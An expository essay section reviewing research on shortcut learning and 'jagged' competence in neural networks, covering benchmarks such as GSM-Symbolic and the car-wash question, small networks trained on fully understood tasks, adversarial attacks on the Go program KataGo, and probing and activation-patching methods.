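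*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that not every sentence should be reversible. For example, "Paris is a city" doesn't make Paris the answer to every question about a city. According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), reversal failures persist even in models that read in both directions and fill in text in any order, and asymmetries in the data are one proposed reason.

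The reversal curse limits what a model can retrieve from its weights, but a difficult proof may depend little on such retrieval, because the model can use a statement in either direction once it has written the statement down.

### Familiar pictures with the opposite answer

Li and colleagues tested for shortcuts on image questions with Concept Hacking, an experiment they added to the CoreCognition benchmark. They took 45 of its questions and altered each image so that the same question had the opposite answer. In one scenario, a bridge looks narrower in the distance. A model may have learned to answer that such narrowing is only an effect of perspective, which is wrong for the altered image.

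A model counted as having the ability only if it answered both the original and the altered version correctly. If it got only the original right, its success was attributed to a shortcut. If it got the original wrong, the failure was attributed to a missing ability, regardless of how it did on the altered version.

Some models, including GPT-4o, did well on the original images and worse than chance on the altered ones. Others did the reverse, and most scored above chance on both versions but below people. Almost none did equally well on the two. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models get better at shortcuts rather than at understanding, but they also report no straightforward relation between model size and vulnerability to the altered images, which undercuts that conclusion.

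Guessing can't explain a score below chance, so GPT-4o must have been giving the old answer to many of the new pictures. But a model that failed to detect the alteration would do the same. Concept Hacking therefore shows that the answers often stayed the same when the pictures changed, without identifying the cue GPT-4o relied on.

### Five small kiwis

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 school mathematics problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions, which Mirzadeh and colleagues took as a sign that models match patterns from training instead of reasoning.

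That result has not held up well. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and analysed the results with a statistical method that accounts for differences in problem difficulty. Only eight models showed a significant change, and half of those changes were explained by the larger numbers in the new versions of the problems. A decline caused by harder arithmetic is weak evidence that a model can't reason. GPT-4o had barely declined even in the original test.

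The other change, adding irrelevant clauses to the problems, lowered accuracy by up to 65 percentage points. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Seeing eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause didn't help most models. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models had learned to turn such statements into operations, as when they treated any mention of a discount as a multiplication.

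Leaving out the small kiwis may be a reasonable interpretation, because school problems seldom mention a number for no reason. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this explanation with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Mirzadeh and colleagues hadn't released their clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones, and accuracy again dropped sharply. GPT-5.5 then classified the clauses and judged only 117 of them truly irrelevant. On those, accuracy fell by no more than two points, which could easily be chance.

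This weakens the original conclusion considerably, but the filter is flawed because a language model, GPT-5.5, decided which clauses were irrelevant. If GPT-5.5 shares the tendency to treat any number as relevant, it would have removed exactly the clauses that expose this tendency in other models. A second model used as a judge kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, again with no significant drop, but it could share the same tendency. Human judges would provide a better check, since most people would probably still count a small kiwi as a kiwi.

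### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, a puzzle for chatbots spread on social media. Should someone who wants their car washed at a place 50 metres from home walk or drive there? Most chatbots recommended walking, which leaves the car at home. In a follow-up by the company Opper AI, only five of 53 models answered correctly every time.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how two parts of the question influence the answer. They used seven open models because they could read the exact probabilities these models gave to "walk" and "drive". Their score is the logarithm of the probability of "walk" divided by the probability of "drive", so it is positive when the model favours walking. Six of the seven models favoured walking in all six wordings of the question.

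Li and colleagues first replaced either the short distance with "100km away" or the goal of washing the car with "buy a coffee", so that each replacement had the opposite implication to the original. In the six models that favoured walking, changing the distance moved the score 8.7 to 38 times as much as changing the goal. But 100 km is an extreme replacement, and with vaguer wording the ratio was only 1.2 to 19. The researchers therefore treat these ratios as a rough indication and put more weight on a second experiment.

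That experiment varied the distance to the car wash and to a coffee shop from 10 metres to 100 km. Walking to the coffee shop makes sense if it is near, but a model that accounted for the need to bring the car would favour driving to the car wash at every distance. For each of four models, the table shows the scores at 10 metres and the first tested distance at which the model switched to driving.

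| Model | Car wash, score at 10 m | Coffee, score at 10 m | Drives to car wash from | Drives to coffee from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +5.0 | +13.8 | 200 m | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.9 | +8.4 | 2 km | 5 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +2.7 | +4.6 | 3 km | never |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.1 | +0.9 | 10 m | 500 m |

A score of +4.9 means that "walk" is about 130 times as likely as "drive". In all seven models, the car-wash scores fell with distance much as the coffee scores did, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.97. The goal of washing the car lowered the scores by a roughly constant amount, but it acted as only one factor weighed against the short distance, when it should have settled the question.

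GPT-OSS-120B, the one model that got the question right, followed the same pattern. It barely favours walking even when the trip is for coffee 10 metres away, so a modest push towards driving was enough to produce the correct answer. That answer therefore doesn't show that it understood the question any better than the other models did.

### Is the question ambiguous?

One objection is that "walk" could be a sensible answer, because the car might already be at the car wash. Anyone who asks whether to walk presumably has a reason to consider it. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes an open model whose written reasoning briefly mentioned this possibility and then dropped it. That suggests the model's answer didn't depend on the car already being there, but the evidence is one model's written reasoning.

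Li and colleagues dealt with the objection more thoroughly by building 100 pairs of questions that people agree on. In each pair, changing a few words removes the hidden constraint and reverses the sensible choice. For example, replacing a couch with a lamp can make it reasonable to carry the item home on foot. Five people judged each version, and at least four had to agree. Of 141 candidate scenarios, 41 didn't make the final set. One of those 41 has the same label as the car wash question in the researchers' larger benchmark, so the famous question seems to have failed this test. It's unclear from the recorded reason whether people disagreed about the question or its edited version.

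The pairs also identify a model that always chooses the cautious option. Such a model would score 100% on questions with a hidden constraint, but it would also recommend driving to the car wash to buy a gift card, which doesn't require the car. The table shows how often people and four of the ten models chose the cautious option in each version. A respondent who answered every question correctly would choose it 100% of the time with the constraint and 0% without it.

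| | Constraint applies (%) | Constraint removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 31 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80 | 39 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro distinguished the two versions as well as people did, although the people's score is inflated because their own judgements were used to select the questions. The other nine models did worse than people, mostly because they applied constraints that weren't there. The original failure persisted mainly on questions where something has to be at the destination. The models chose correctly on those 73% of the time, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of constraint. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they chose driving only 46% of the time on average. The ambiguity of one question can't explain these results.

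*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse scores on 1,145 requests that can't work, such as refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, objected and declined to proceed in 54.8% of cases. Wu and colleagues kept questions that a strong model had failed, so this score makes the problem look more common than it is. Every question contains a trap, so a model that objected to everything would get full marks. The most useful result is that adding irrelevant numbers to a request made failure more likely, as we would expect if models were using a shortcut based on numbers.

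Many of these models have the missing knowledge. Wu and colleagues could often get it by asking about the constraint separately. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), a template made a model write down its task before answering the car-wash question. The model recommended driving in all 17 trials where it described the task as getting the car to the car wash, and failed in the three where it described it as getting the person there. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that the template worked in all 100 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but in at most 30% of trials when it was part of a long set of instructions like those companies use.

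Li and colleagues tried three similar prompts on their question pairs. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model clearly improved the model's ability to tell the two versions of a question apart, and the improvement was slight. A prompt that corrects a model's answer to the car-wash question may just be making the model more cautious.

### When a shortcut is an explanation

Any collection of errors will correlate with something in the questions, so a researcher who examines failures afterwards can nearly always find a cue to blame. Whether a cue counts as a shortcut also depends on what the tester intended. Texture is a good guide to elephants in ordinary photographs, but it misleads when a tester puts elephant skin on the image of a cat. Calling a cue a shortcut explains a failure only if the researcher names the cue beforehand and then shows that the model's answers follow it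 when it leads to the wrong answer.

HANS meets this standard because McCoy and colleagues predicted which sentence pairs would mislead models and which wrong answer the models would give. The grading experiment by Sun and colleagues also meets it, because they suspected the final answer beforehand and changed only that. The car-wash experiment began with a failure that was already famous, but a flat line for the car wash in the comparison with the coffee shop would have refuted the shortcut explanation.

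The evidence from irrelevant clauses is weaker, because researchers still disagree about which clauses are irrelevant. Concept Hacking does not identify the cue. Calling GPT-4's method for the problem about Alice's brothers and sisters a shortcut adds nothing until someone identifies the cue that makes GPT-4 succeed with one pair of numbers and fail with another.

Shortcuts explain the failures with tangled ropes even less well. A model that switches ropes at a crossing isn't obviously following a misleading cue. It may fail because the picture has no cue that could replace tracing the rope. In that case, shortcuts that worked during training might explain why the model never learned to trace ropes, but this explanation would need evidence from training.

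### Shortcuts and new mathematics

Shortcuts can make a model look better at a hard task than it is. If the hard test contains a cue to the answer and the simple test doesn't, a model with neither ability can pass the hard test and fail the simple one. This may explain some high scores on multiple-choice tests and familiar types of problem.

Shortcuts and shallow associations can't explain the proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture. A shortcut helps when a model can reach the right answer for the wrong reason, such as by choosing option C on a multiple-choice question or answering "follows" when asked whether a conclusion follows. The proof checker Lean checks the reasoning itself, so a model can't succeed by guessing an answer. The training data also didn't contain a proof to recall, since the conjecture was still open.

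Shallow associations could still have helped to find the proof. A phrase in a problem may bring up a technique that has worked on similar problems, and mathematicians often use hunches like this. Suppose a model's associations give a valid next step 95% of the time and a proof needs 200 steps. Without checking, the model would complete the proof about once in 28,000 attempts. If it can detect each bad step and try again, it would need to try about 211 steps on average. Unreliable associations can therefore produce a long, correct proof, provided that a reliable check rejects the mistakes.

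Lean can do this. A model's own checking is less reliable, since even the frontier models that Sun and colleagues tested often accepted damaged reasoning when the final answer was correct.

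## What do networks trained on fully understood tasks show?

Some researchers train a network only on a small task they designed, because nobody can list everything a competition problem requires or find every cue in a large model's training data that the model could use instead. They know which simpler quantities the small task depends on, and for any input they can calculate each quantity's correct value and check whether the network represents it. They also know how often each quantity mattered in the training data.

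### Five sums, one of them needed

Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, built a two-layer task whose lower layer is simple addition. A board has five slots, and each of four records adds a weight to one slot, so every board has five sums. The upper layer uses only the sum in slot 1. A board is low if that sum is 12 or less, high if it is 24 or more, and neutral in between. A high board turns a hidden switch on, a low board turns it off, and a neutral board leaves it unchanged. The switch sets the odds for the next board.

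| Switch | Next board low | Next board neutral | Next board high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| On | 25% | 25% | 50% |

The network reads the boards in order and predicts these odds without being given the sums or the switch. To do well, it has to classify slot 1 on each board and remember whether the last non-neutral board was high or low.

After training, a linear probe could read the slot 1 sum from the network's internal activity on 97–98% of boards, up from 26–37% before training. The probe's accuracy on the other four slots fell from 24–37% to 5–10%. Part of that fall comes from how the probe weights rare values. A more flexible probe still read those sums about 38% of the time, so the network had not erased them. When Tsiokos changed the task so that any of the five slots could matter, linear probes read all five sums on 88–95% of boards. Unlike a person, who can use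 the same skill to add up any column, the first network became good only at the column its training rewarded.

The three trained networks' predictions were excellent on average. Tsiokos measured error as the gap, in bits, between the predicted and true odds. The networks' average errors were 0.00007 to 0.0003 bits, compared with 0.0135 bits for a predictor that reads the current board perfectly but has no memory. He then constructed 576 test histories, each a low or high board followed by up to eight neutral ones. On the worst of these, each network misplaced about 25 percentage points of probability. This is the full difference between the two rows of the table, so the network was predicting as if the switch were in the wrong position.

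A short calculation shows how the average can hide this. Using the "on" row when the switch is off costs

$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.25}+0.25\log_2\frac{0.25}{0.25}+0.25\log_2\frac{0.25}{0.5}=0.25 \text{ bits}$$

A network that made this mistake at about one position in 800, and was otherwise perfect, would have an average error of 0.0003 bits. Long neutral runs are much rarer than that. Each board has a 25% chance of being neutral, so the next eight boards are all neutral only once in 65,536 times. Tsiokos later added histories with long neutral runs to the training. Errors on these runs were smaller than in his previous study, though the two studies also differed in other ways. None of the nine networks trained on the prediction alone met his standard.

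The networks also misclassified some boards. Of 24,435 possible sets of sums, three networks put 58, 328 and 87, respectively, in the wrong category. More than 90% of these errors were within about one unit of a cut-off, at sums of 11 to 13 or 23 to 25, although fewer than 4% of the boards are in that range. The rest were at sums of 9 and 10. A probe can therefore be right 97% of the time even though the network is unreliable at the values where the answer changes.

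### When a correct sum doesn't help

Tsiokos also trained networks to report all five sums alongside the prediction. This made the predictions worse, with 473 to 815 misread boards instead of 58 to 328. The part of the network that made the prediction didn't receive the reported sums. In a separate experiment, he fed the sums into that part and changed nothing else. Misreads fell from 331, 725 and 637 to 117, 43 and 39 when he kept training the sums, and to 259, 69 and 58 when he froze them. The connected and disconnected networks saw the same data, so this difference can't be explained by gaps in what a system has seen, which is how the economist Joshua Gans explains jaggedness.

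The format of the sums mattered too. Three networks misread 0, 0 and 2 boards when given the exact sums with a separate input for every possible value, but 317, 121 and 10 when given the same sums as fractions of 36. This is probably because the network then has to separate 12/36 from 13/36, which are only 0.03 apart, though Tsiokos did not test this.

Further training can also damage a network's ability to compute sums correctly. One component got the sums right in all 1,555 test cases, but after a single step of training on the prediction alone, it was right in only 393, 5 and 518 cases in the three runs. When Tsiokos stopped the prediction's corrections from reaching this component, it still got every case right. With a learning rate ten times smaller, at least 1,468 cases stayed correct. Continuing to train on the sums as well as the prediction also preserved nearly all of them.

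These results come from one author, whose own theory of layered descriptions motivated the task. The networks have about 40,000 parameters, and he trained only three per condition. He examined 42 histories on which the later networks failed. In 20, the network had misread the current board, and in three it seemed to have lost track of the past, but he found no cause for the other 19. Some networks that received the exact sums also failed his tests. A probe's success doesn't prove that the network uses the information the probe reads.

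### A puzzle one move from its solution

Few people would call the layered sums hard, so the 15 puzzle is closer to the pattern that makes people distrust language models. The puzzle is a four-by-four grid with 15 numbered tiles and one empty square, and the player slides tiles into the gap until they are in order. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) wrote each solved puzzle as a sentence: sixteen symbols for the starting board, one symbol for each tile moved, and a full stop at the end. A conventional algorithm solved a million random boards, and Bhatia trained a small GPT from scratch on the resulting sentences to predict the next symbol.

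The model solved 2,998 of 3,000 new boards, and in 2,996 of them it made exactly the moves the algorithm would have made. It can't have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible arrangements. Then Bhatia gave it a board one move from solved. The model made a few moves and tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It did the same with a board already solved, where it only had to write the full stop. On both boards, it gave its first wrong move a probability of more than 97%.

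Bhatia attributes this to the training data. Only about one in three million random boards is within 20 moves of its solution, so a million training boards probably included none. The model's accuracy is close to perfect at the distances common in training and drops steeply for easier boards.

Here the harder task does contain the simpler one. Every solution passes through a board one move from the end, and the model made that last move correctly 2,998 times. A person would see the same tiles whether they reached that board or started from it, but the model receives different text in the two cases. At the end of a long solution, it has the scrambled starting board and a list of perhaps 80 moves. At the start of the easy puzzle, it has 16 symbols for the board and no moves, and in training a long solution almost always followed the starting board. The model never needed a rule for picking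 a move from the current board alone. It may still work out the current board internally during a long solution, but its moves alone don't show whether it does.

### A street map that the routes don't show

Taxi directions have a similar format, with a start, a goal and a list of moves. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions through Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections joined by one-way or two-way streets. One model learned from shortest routes, a second from routes that were shortest after each street's length had been randomly changed, and a third from random walks. Nearly all the turns the models proposed were legal. The first model found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of starting points and destinations.

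Legal turns are weaker evidence of a map than they seem. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which two players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs tall, until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a move is illegal only when the chosen column is full.

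They therefore reconstructed the map implied by each model's routes, adding a false street only when a route could not fit the real ones. For the model trained on random walks, this map included streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors. The map from those routes looked much more like Manhattan, so the model's errors were not just random.

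They also forced the models to take detours. At each turn, with some probability, they replaced the model's choice with the legal turn to which it had assigned the lowest probability. The table gives the percentage of routes that still reached the destination legally.

| Training data | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99 | 66 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
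| Shortest routes, altered lengths | 96 | 64 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 51 |

The model trained on random walks did learn an accurate street map, although Vafa and colleagues had concluded that all three models were very far from recovering it. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found the map in the model's internal activity. From that activity, they could identify 99.6% of intersections at least 90% of the time, and for 89.2% of the street connections they tested, they could predict which intersection a given move would lead to. The model's moves depend on this information. When they edited its activity to place the taxi at a neighbouring intersection, its next move was right for the new position in 93% of 200 test cases, compared with 8% after similar edits using random intersections.

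The model makes errors because it sometimes misrepresents the taxi's position. More than 4,500 intersections share a small part of its internal activity, so their patterns overlap. Normally the pattern for the true position is strongest, but it weakens on long rides that are still far from the goal. The pattern for another intersection can then cause a turn that is illegal at the taxi's true position. These errors follow the layout of the wrong intersection, which may be why they distorted the reconstructed map more than random errors did. Only 0.1% of positions in training are that deep into a ride and that far from the goal, compared with 5.4% in the test.

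Beckmann and colleagues confirmed this by strengthening the pattern for the correct intersection after every move. The share of test rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success under heavy detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. More than a quarter of the detour rides still failed, so either losing track of position is only part of the problem or the correction was too weak.

The models trained on shortest routes do seem to have poor maps. In the one trained on unaltered lengths, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections and recover 23.5% of street connections. Using a different probe, Vafa and colleagues had correctly identified the current intersection in 91% of cases, so the 12.7% figure depends heavily on the method and the standard. But these models also failed the detours almost completely. Size doesn't explain why they did worse than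 the model trained on random walks, because the model trained on altered lengths was just as large and did no better than the smaller one trained on unaltered lengths.

The difference between training on shortest routes and training on random walks probably comes from the routes themselves. On a shortest route, the direction of the goal and the last few turns often suggest the next turn, and the taxi never takes streets that lead away from the goal. A random walk may take any street, so to predict it well, the model has to represent the current intersection and the streets that leave it.

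### Orbits without a law of gravity

Isaac Newton's law says that the force between a planet and its sun depends on their masses and the distance between them:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits almost perfectly has some equivalent of Newton's law. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted positions in new systems with an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further on a small number of correct forces to see how it would extend them to other cases, since a model that already computed something like Newton's law should need only a few examples.

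Its force predictions were poor. The researchers used a program that searches for formulas to fit the model's predictions for five groups of solar systems. It found a different formula for each group. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

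Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. They further trained a move-predicting network to output the whole board. Its boards often contained errors, but they frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real board. The network represented enough of the board to predict which moves could come next, which was all its original training had rewarded.

Predicting an orbit doesn't require knowing the force either. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained why, and a network given enough of an orbit can continue the curve. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) showed this in a simplified version of the task. When the network received the last 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (*R*² of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it received only two positions,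 the results reversed, with 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

Two positions don't trace much of a curve, but they are enough for a method based on force. If **r** is the planet's position and **a** its acceleration, which is the force divided by its mass, then over a short time Δ*t*

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1}\approx 2\mathbf{r}_t-\mathbf{r}_{t-1}+\mathbf{a}_t\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the sun. A network limited to two positions has to include that bend in every prediction.

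The networks that fitted ellipses predicted future positions more accurately, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to small errors. More of the usual training would therefore not favour a switch to forces. Liu and colleagues found a second obstacle in the original model. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with no indication that neighbouring symbols stood for neighbouring places. The force depends on distance, but even after training on 20 billion symbols, the model had only a rough internal map of space.

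### Encircled groups in Go

In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones and capture a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, learned mostly by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program purely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, yet it loses to human amateurs.

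The researchers' project page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes how the attacker builds a small group, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds the ring of stones KataGo has just made. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. Wang and colleagues report that it typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Searching ahead helps, but KataGo still lost 72% of games when it examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

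People can teach a novice to defend against this attack, but retraining KataGo did not protect it against a modified version. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its practice games from positions like those in the attack, and the original attacker almost stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then retrained the attacker. Using a larger, more elongated ring, it won 56% of games against KataGo's May 2024 network, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

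They next alternated nine rounds of attack and defence, with 18% of the defender's practice games played against the latest attacker. The defender learned to beat the earlier attackers nearly every time, but the final attacker still won 42% of games when the defender examined 65,536 positions per move. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender, won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move but only 4% when it examined 4,096. The defence therefore made attacks require more computing power but did not remove the weakness. To people, the variants differ only slightly and are about equally easy to answer.

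KataGo's main developer suggested that the cause might be its convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods and may judge a group's safety by a local method that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a strong Go program that uses a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The program still lost 78% of games to an adapted attacker. They now suspect the cause is self-play, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never encounter a ring of this kind in a position where misjudging it loses the game.

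*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that ELF OpenGo, an earlier superhuman program, often mishandled ladders, the zigzag chases that beginners learn early. KataGo's designers worked around this problem by giving their network an extra input that marks which stones a ladder can capture, so it didn't have to learn this from its own games.

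KataGo gained a transformer network of its own in 2026. The Go analysis service AI Sensei reports in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that the new network makes fewer misreads in complicated fights. This report doesn't test the network against a trained attacker, and the 2024 transformer's losses suggest that it may still be vulnerable to encirclement.

### What each network needed for its training score

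In each of these cases, we can ask whether a network could score well in training without the simple quantity.

| Network | Simple quantity | Needed for a high training score? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layered sums | Sum in slot 1 | Yes | Learned, but unreliable near the cut-offs |
| Layered sums | Sums in the other slots | No | Hard to read from the network |
| 15 puzzle | Best move from a nearly solved starting board | No | Fails |
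| Taxi, random walks | Current intersection | Yes | Learned, but sometimes lost on long rides |
| Taxi, shortest routes | Current intersection | Probably only in part | Poor map, fails with detours |
| Orbits, long history | Force | No | Fits ellipses instead |
| Go, self-play | Safety of an encircled group | No | Misjudged |

The networks generally learned what their training scores depended on. When a good score didn't require a quantity, they usually hadn't learned it or had learned only a rough version. This helps explain several of the failures. A person who could predict orbits to four decimal places would probably have studied physics, but the network was trained only to predict the next position.

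However, a quantity can be necessary for a task overall but matter very little in particular cases. The layered-sums network had to compute the slot 1 category, but misclassifying a few boards near the cut-offs barely changed its training score. The random-walk model had to track its position, but it seldom trained on positions that were late in a ride and far from the goal. Both models' failures cluster in cases that have little effect on the average training score.

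The retrained Go programs are harder to fit into this account. During the nine rounds of attack and defence, the program lost games when it misjudged a ring, so its score depended on judging rings correctly. It learned to handle the rings it had met, but a new attacker found others it still misjudged. Making a simple quantity matter in training corrected the known failures but did not teach the program the general rule, which a beginner can learn from an explanation.

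## Is the simple ability missing from the representation, or present but unused?

The training objective helps predict which quantities a network will learn, but a wrong answer doesn't show whether the network learned them. A vision-language model might misjudge which of two objects is closer because it has no usable information about depth, in which case it needs a better image encoder. If it has the information but answers from some other cue, the layers that produce the answer need different training.

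### Competence and performance

In the 1960s, the linguist Noam Chomsky separated competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, how the speaker uses it on a particular occasion. People lose track of sentences with several nested clauses, but linguists usually blame limited memory for this, not a gap in their knowledge of grammar. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons of people and machines need the same distinction, because the two often take a test under different constraints. An image classifier that labels a meaningless pattern "armadillo", for example, has to pick one of its fixed labels and can't answer "nothing". When Firestone and a colleague made people choose among such labels, the people picked the classifier's answer more often than chance would predict.

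Andrew Lampinen found a similar mismatch in a comparison of people and language models on nested sentences. The people had received instructions and practice, while the models had received only the sentences. When given a short prompt with some examples, a large model did better than the people. Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf warn of two errors in such comparisons. One is overlooking something incidental that blocks a model's performance, as the token limit did in the longest Tower of Hanoi puzzles. The other is denying that a model has an ability merely because its method differs from the human one.

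The distinction is easy to abuse, though. If a model's defenders blame every failure on the test conditions, no score can count against the model's competence, so they need to support that explanation with evidence from outside the failed test.

Asking a question differently can sometimes suggest that an ability is present but unused. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Ignorance of MLLMs*, gave models pairs of questions about the same picture, one positive and one negative. Models could answer the positive question correctly, which suggested that they had registered the content, and still get the negative one wrong. According to *Difficult Task Yes but Simple Task No* (2024), models can describe a picture correctly but answer a yes-or-no question about it wrongly, even though the description contains the answer. When no wording produces a correct answer, researchers have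 to look inside the network to find out whether the ability is there.

### Reading a network's activity

To train a linear probe, researchers leave the network itself unchanged. They run it on many inputs, record the activity **h** of one layer as a list of numbers, and label each input with the property of interest, such as whether the mug is closer than the sofa. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds a constant *b* and converts the total into a probability:

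$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}+b)}}$$

The researchers fit the weights **w** on some of the inputs and measure the probe's accuracy on the rest.

A probe can reach high accuracy without revealing much about the network. It may memorise which words go with which labels, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains. Researchers check for this by assigning labels to words at random and retraining the probe. If it does nearly as well on the random labels, its original success came largely from memorising.

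The probe's complexity matters too. A photograph of tangled ropes contains the information about where each rope leads, so a probe powerful enough to trace ropes would succeed on the raw pixels. Saying that information is "present" is therefore informative only if a simple method can read it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes whether information exists in the activity, whether a linear probe can read it, and how complex a decoder it requires. A linear probe can also miss information that the network has. For example, a linear probe given two yes/no inputs can't tell whether they match, because it only computes a weighted sum of them, but a slightly more complex decoder can.

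Even if a probe can read information perfectly from a network, the network may not use it. Suppose a layer passes on two numbers, *a* and *b*, and the network's output is 3*a* + 0*b*. A probe can read *b* perfectly, but changing *b* doesn't affect the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that real networks also carry unused information left over from earlier processing. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites a 2021 finding by Ravichander and colleagues that language models can encode linguistic properties their task doesn't require.

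### Changing a network's activity

To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers change that information and see what happens to the output. One method is to delete the direction in the network's activity from which a probe reads the information. Elazar and colleagues did this with language models in 2021 and, according to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), found that a probe's accuracy on a property need not match the property's importance for the task. The deletion has to remove all of the information, or the network may use what remains. It also has to leave everything else intact, because other damage could lower performance on the task too.

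Another method, activation patching, replaces part of a network's activity with activity from a run on a different input. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a circuit with four yes/no inputs that helps to explain the logic. One part of the circuit records whether inputs 1 and 2 match, another records whether inputs 3 and 4 match, and the output is yes if the two records agree.

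Suppose researchers think a network works like this circuit. They run it on an input where only the first pair matches, so the records differ and the output is no. Then they replace the activity that supposedly records the first pair with the corresponding activity from a run where that pair didn't match. Both records should now indicate a mismatch, and the output should change to yes. Roughly, Geiger and colleagues count a network as implementing an algorithm if changes to its activity have the same effects as the corresponding changes to the algorithm.

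### Represented but not passed on

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, used both probes and patching on networks whose task has an exact formula. They trained small transformers to find one digit of a number in another base. Given a number *N*, a base *B* and a digit position *D*, counted from zero at the right, the answer is

$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

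For example, 255 in base 7 is 513. Dividing 255 by 7 gives about 36.4, which rounds down to 36. The remainder when 36 is divided by 7 is 1, the middle digit.

Three networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of number and base that were not in the training data. Linear probes made it look as though the networks followed the formula. At the position where a network receives *D*, the probes recovered *B* to the power *D* almost perfectly (*R*² of 1.00) and the quotient nearly as well (0.96).

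Darade and Thorat then replaced what the output positions read from that place with what they would have read for a different input. Changing only the number or only the base left every answer the same, but changing only the digit position switched 99.84% of the answers to the ones for the new position. The output positions were therefore reading only *D* there. If they had been reading the quotient, which depends on all three inputs, the answers would have changed in all three cases.

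The probes had also done well on untrained networks, in some cases nearly as well as on the trained ones, so much of what they detected came from the architecture and the input format. Darade and Thorat did not work out how the networks finally combine the number, the base and the position, and the last steps may still involve a quotient computed elsewhere. But the networks' answers did not depend on the quotient the probes found. Tsiokos's layered-sums networks had a similar gap, since they could produce correct sums that never reached the part making the prediction.

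### Pictures that an encoder confuses

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) provides the best-known evidence that vision-language models lack visual information. Most open models of the time used an image encoder called CLIP, which learned by matching pictures to captions. The researchers looked for pairs of pictures that CLIP encodes almost identically (a similarity above 0.95, where 1 is the maximum) but that DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, encodes differently (below 0.6). They wrote 300 simple questions about 150 of these pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right.

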